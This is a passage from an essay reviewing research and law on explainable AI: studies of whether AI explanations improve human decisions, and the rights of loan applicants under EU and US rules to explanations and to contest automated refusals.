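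The formula also shows why the choice of test cases matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the advice more often, such as a confident tone, counts as an improvement.

Mishra and colleagues found a clearer case of people simply following the AI when they showed some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. People followed the AI more when the verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had designed the study so that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. Across all the cars, people who saw the separate verdicts overruled wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't.

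In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower.

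People's confidence can also rise when their accuracy doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions with 37.0% accuracy alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation, while their confidence increased. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so this is much weaker evidence than the other two experiments.

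As AI becomes more accurate, studies of this kind will show a benefit more easily. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same four-point rise in obedience improves accuracy by 3.6 points. The AI's remaining errors will have less effect on average accuracy, although catching them may be the only reason to keep a person involved.

### When explanations might help

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people useful information they lack or draws their attention to information they have overlooked. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applied this idea by estimating how well an ideal decision maker could do with a person's own judgment, the AI's prediction and the explanation, then comparing that with how well people did. In an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In another, on whether a text was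 positive or negative, the explanations could add almost nothing to people's own judgments and, unsurprisingly, people barely improved. The radiologists in Hatherley and colleagues' defense of medical explanations may have benefited because the maps pointed to places they would otherwise have missed.

The type of explanation may also matter. In a stock trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people followed confident but wrong AI advice more often when it was justified with examples than with rules or important features. This is possibly because users can check the condition in a rule, while a similar case that turned out well only encourages them. One experiment on stocks is not enough evidence to prefer rules in general.

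People might also need practice. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 better, but the margin of error includes a small loss.

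Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Marusich and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the simpler claim that feedback is enough to make explanations help. Participants saw after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy, though twenty cases may have been too few for them to learn how reliable the AI was.

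### Trust in a ruling against you

In some studies, the person reading the explanation isn't the one who decides. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case decided with AI assistance. Some read about how the AI worked, some read about how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

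On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of the process and to 4.33 after one of the outcome. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected.

A court that explains itself may well deserve credit for showing respect, but that doesn't mean people should have more confidence in its reliability, which is what the first scale measured. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which should rest on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than try to win users' trust with explanations.

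The Dublin experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the rulings were imaginary and therefore neither right nor wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 real rulings are mistaken, and explanations reduce appeals from 50% to 40% whether or not the ruling is right. The number of mistaken rulings that nobody appeals then rises from 10 to 12. Good explanations would discourage people from appealing the 80 correct rulings and give those who lost the other 20 a reason to appeal. Researchers could test for this by giving participants case files, some with known legal errors, and checking whether explanations reduced appeals only where there was no error.

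### How researchers test their own methods

Most papers that propose explanation methods include no test on people. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Rudin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods and 11% included user studies. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a lower figure for the wider literature.

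Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to do the counting, then checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so the survey's percentages are approximate. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Neither problem is likely to reverse a gap as wide as 77% to 11%.

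They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. Yet 23.5% had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not evaluated whether they were, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement than because rigorous research supported it.

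User satisfaction is some evidence that the methods help, especially in debugging, where a developer can see whether the fix worked. But people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The experiments with language models also show that people can rely more on an explained answer, or feel surer of it, without being right more often.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation is for, and how to test it, before inventing more methods. They consider three objections:

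- Many existing methods are so flawed that it would be better to abandon them than to build foundations under them. They reply that the foundations would be goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about old ones.
- New methods can give practitioners useful results quickly, while foundations take years. They reply that this neglects larger gains later and wastes effort on dead ends.
- Deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, and explanation methods might too. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because its predictions kept improving, and explanation methods have none.

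The last reply is convincing about the present, but it is a better argument for improving measurement than for developing theory. If researchers agreed on tests of whether explanations help people make better decisions, they could improve explanation methods by trial and error, much as they improved neural networks.

### A trial for one use

No experiment can show that explanations help people decide in general, but a lender could find out whether they help its own loan officers. It would take past applications with known outcomes and randomly assign officers to four groups:

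1. Officers who decide without the model.
2. Officers who see the model's recommendation.
3. Officers who see the recommendation and a real explanation.
4. Officers who see the recommendation and a sham explanation of the same length and style, which contains no information about the applicant or the model.

If the third group did better than the second but no better than the fourth, the explanations would be working by persuading the officers. The lender should report separately how often officers followed right recommendations and how often they overruled wrong ones, and weight the mistakes by their cost. It should also match the officers' normal working conditions. If they usually see the recommendation immediately, making them decide before seeing it could improve their judgment during the trial but not afterward.

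The trial would have to be large. If officers overrule 40% of wrong recommendations, each group would need to see about 1,530 of them to give the lender an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 45%. If each officer reviewed 100 applications and the model was wrong about 20, each group would need at least 77 officers, and more in practice because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. Mishra and colleagues' participants saw about 480 wrong verdicts with reasons and 480 without, so their experiment could easily have missed an improvement of this size.

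Past records cover only approved applicants, so the trial would show whether explanations help officers catch bad approvals, but not whether they help catch mistaken refusals.

A company that wants explanations for its engineers would run a different trial. It could plant known faults in some copies of a model, give half the engineers the explanations, and count the real faults and false alarms each group reported.

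## What a person refused by a model is owed

A refused loan applicant can accept the decision and find out what would get them a loan next time, such as a stable job. Researchers call this recourse. The applicant can instead try to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed. The ability to do this is called contestability. If the applicant already has a stable job that the lender failed to record, advice to find one describes the model correctly but doesn't help them.

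### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a computer alone that significantly affect someone. A lender may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person consents, but Article 22 then lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

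The main ruling on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said CK needed the mathematical formula and her own value for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so she could check what Dun & Bradstreet had told her.

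The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company can't refuse to explain just because the calculation is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The company would also have to explain why the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the score it sent CK.

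Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also meant that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Because the expert's list would have contained other people's data, CK may have to rely on a judge to check the company's account.

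A lender can't avoid these duties just by buying its scores from another company. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Two newer EU laws also cover some decisions in which a person has the final say. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, consumers whose creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data can ask a human at the lender for a clear explanation, present their own view, and request a review of both the check and the decision. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states must apply the directive from November 20, 2026.

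The other law, the AI Act, lets people ask an organization that used certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role and the main elements of the organization's decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. They can ask only if the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that AI used to assess creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

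The loan applicant cannot use Article 86 yet. *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives August 2, 2026 as the general starting date, but the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk don't start until December 2, 2027. When the European Commission proposed this kind of delay, it explained in a presentation (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII*, 2025) that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime because no system would yet count as high-risk. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer group BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively, but the article gives them no right to a review.

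### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from these requirements. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, neither of which exempts AI, so it would apply even without that guidance.

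The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the lender uses the points system from the first section, which gives two points for low debt and one each for a high income and a stable job, and approves applicants who reach three. The average applicant gets one point for debt and half a point for each of the others. The refused applicant is above average on debt and below average on income and job, so the lender would correctly give income and job as its reasons.

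The method works less well for someone with high debt, a high income and no stable job. This person is a point below average on debt and half a point below on job, so the lender might give both as reasons. But a stable job would raise the total only from one point to two, and the lender would still refuse. "No stable job" accurately describes a factor in the score, but it is poor advice unless the lender adds that the debt would also have to come down.

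### An error somewhere nearby

The European judges said the main purpose of an explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals give people only weak grounds for contesting a decision.

They start by separating two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. Nobody can know that in advance, so a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold τ. The decision that an applicant's features x warrant is

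d(x) = approve if P(repays | x) > τ, otherwise refuse

A refusal is epistemically incorrect if it differs from d(x). This can happen when the model estimates the probability badly or the lender's record of x is wrong.

An explanation can suggest such an error when it conflicts with what people know about lending. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. If a larger loan should never be easier to get, the model has made a mistake. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal, since the applicant may have been a bad risk at both amounts.

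A conflict with LIME alone is even weaker evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the true chance of repayment rises from about 0.5 to 0.7 as a feature increases, while the model's estimate falls from about 1 to 0.6. The model gets the direction of the effect wrong, but with a threshold of 0.5 it makes the right decision about everyone in that range.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that an anchor's conflict with a correct rule about who deserves a loan shows only an error somewhere nearby. That is true in their counterexample, where the rule doesn't cover the applicant, but not when it does. If people with large savings should get loans, and the refused applicant has large savings, then the refusal itself is wrong. The applicant could make this complaint without seeing an anchor, however, so it does little to show that anchors are useful.

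The German tree was also a very poor model. It was right about 68% of applicants, when approving everyone would have been right about 70%. Better models may produce fewer absurd counterfactuals, but applicants would then have even less to complain about. In the loan model, low debt, a high income and a stable job can only help, as anyone would expect, so the refused applicant would find nothing odd in any of the explanations, even if they would have repaid the loan.

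### Evidence against this refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the person's own case: equally good models that give different results, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

A lender usually chooses one model from a Rashomon set of many good ones. In the earlier example with nine such models, eight refuse this applicant and one, "approve if debt is low", approves. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of a randomly chosen model being wrong about someone is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller. This is because whichever decision is correct, the models that made the other one are wrong. Here the chance is at least 1 in 9.

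The 1 in 9 figure is the chance that a lender picking a model at random would treat the applicant wrongly, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. In the example, the loan model's rule is the true one, so the refusal is correct on the recorded facts and the model that approves is mistaken. The applicant would have a much better case if eight models approved and the lender happened to use the one that refused. Even then, all nine might share the same error, because they learned from the same records. If the models split about evenly, a person should probably review the application.

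Applicants can more easily contest a refusal when the data is wrong. Suppose the applicant started a permanent job last month, the lender's records don't show it, and the model approves the application once the lender corrects them. To uphold the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data that lenders hold about them and to try a limited number of other inputs. Some errors don't affect the decision. If this applicant had very high debt, for example, the model would still refuse the application after the job record was corrected.

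A fact that the model never considers can also justify a different decision. Suppose that 30% of people with this applicant's debt, income and job status repay, but 80% of those who also have savings equal to the loan do. If the lender approves anyone more likely than not to repay, it should refuse the applicant based on debt, income and job status alone, but approve them if it learns that they have those savings. No explanation of the model could reveal this, because the model doesn't use savings.

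Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that a lender who makes the best use of extra facts makes no more wrong decisions on average. The proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group of applicants who each have a 92% chance. It is wrong about 8% of them. A new fact then divides the group into halves with chances of 96% and 88%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 46% of the group. It may still come out ahead, because a 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as losing a good customer. A new fact can therefore improve a lender's results without reducing the number of people it wrongly refuses.

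Applicants also choose which facts to mention. Someone with savings will bring them up, while someone who expects to lose their job may keep quiet, so a lender that considers only what applicants volunteer will approve too many. Lenders rarely have a model that covers the new fact an applicant raises. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to explain why the fact matters.

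Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this evidence. The right is clearest for recorded data, since the Court of Justice confirmed that people can see their data to check it. The right to give one's point of view plausibly covers overlooked facts. A right to know how rival models would have decided is more doubtful, because it depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on a passage about minimizing errors, and the judges in CK's case didn't discuss it. The lender would also have to train extra models and make sure each was fair. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

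### What counterfactuals can still do

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions by showing which facts had mattered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, agree with the critics that a single counterfactual is seldom enough. But they ask only whether the information justifies a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. By the lower standard, the German applicant has a good case for a review, because a lender that would have lent someone more money than they asked for should at least look at the file again.

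Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. Suppose a hiring model would have given a rejected candidate an interview if they had been white. The candidate can object that the decision depended on race, without having to prove that they would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical complaints out of their analysis, so their claim that explanations alone can't overturn a decision doesn't cover this case.

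Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A search for the smallest change might find that one more year of experience would have been enough, which is true but hides the effect of race. Huang and Grote would let the candidate rely on any counterfactual that shows a dependence on something employers must not use. Candidates may also need to check combinations, since changing race or sex alone might make no difference even when changing both would. With five such features, there are 31 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

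Even the right counterfactual may need support from other facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview. To complain of discrimination, he would also need to show that his disorder had lowered his score and was not a good reason to reject him. Reports from previous jobs indicated that the disorder hadn't affected his work.

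Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or work out private information. In the loan model, seven questions would cover every other kind of applicant. With 30 yes/no features, changing each one alone takes 30 questions and changing each pair takes another 435, so advice on what to ask would be valuable. Huang and Grote agree that showing people their records is a quicker way to find simple errors in the data.

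### The moral case for an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation whatever the law requires. As Huang and Grote describe her view, the right is based on an interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to understand how institutions make decisions about them in order to pursue their goals, and how a mistake came about in order to object to it. She also proposed providing case workers.

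Huang and Grote report two main objections to a right to explanation. One is that it would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people apply to other institutions. This is unconvincing for credit, because American lenders already had to give specific reasons when loan officers made the decisions. The other is that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use an explanation, so it would be better to have independent experts test models, much as regulators test medicines.

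This second objection is a good reason to provide case workers or simpler explanations. But testing can't replace explanation for someone the model gets wrong. If tests show that a model is right about 95% of applicants, the other 5% still need a way to show that it is wrong about them, and they may have evidence that no tester has. To show the error, the loan applicant only needs to know which facts the lender used and what would have changed the result.

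### Citing a rule the model did not follow

A lender might prefer to explain its refusals with a rule of thumb, such as "we refuse people without a stable job". This rule matches the loan model's decision for three of the four kinds of applicant who lack a stable job. Suppose the lender gives it as the reason for refusing someone with high debt, a high income and no stable job. The rule matches the model's decision here too, but the model would have refused this person even with a stable job, because high debt alone was enough for a refusal.

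In the EU, the lender probably can't lawfully give this rule as its explanation. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied" to the person's own data, so it doesn't help that the rule works for most other people. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" is a close parallel, although the judgment was not about rules of thumb. That simple account did not match the assessment behind the refusal, and the judges required an explanation of the assessment itself. Babic and Cohen's clerk, who guessed from the morning's decisions that a judge cared about diplomas, would fail the same test.

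In the United States, the lender could probably mention the lack of a stable job if its model scored that factor, but it couldn't leave out the debt, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. It also couldn't claim to refuse everyone without a stable job, since it approves such applicants if they have low debt and a high income.

Neither legal system requires a long explanation. "We would have approved you if your debt had been low" is short and true of this person. For someone with high debt, a low income and no stable job, no single change would have led to approval, so the lender would have to look for pairs of changes.

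The lender could also truthfully cite its rule of thumb if it used the rule instead of the model to make decisions. The model approves applicants with low debt, a high income and no stable job. The lender would then have to refuse them and defend the rule to them.
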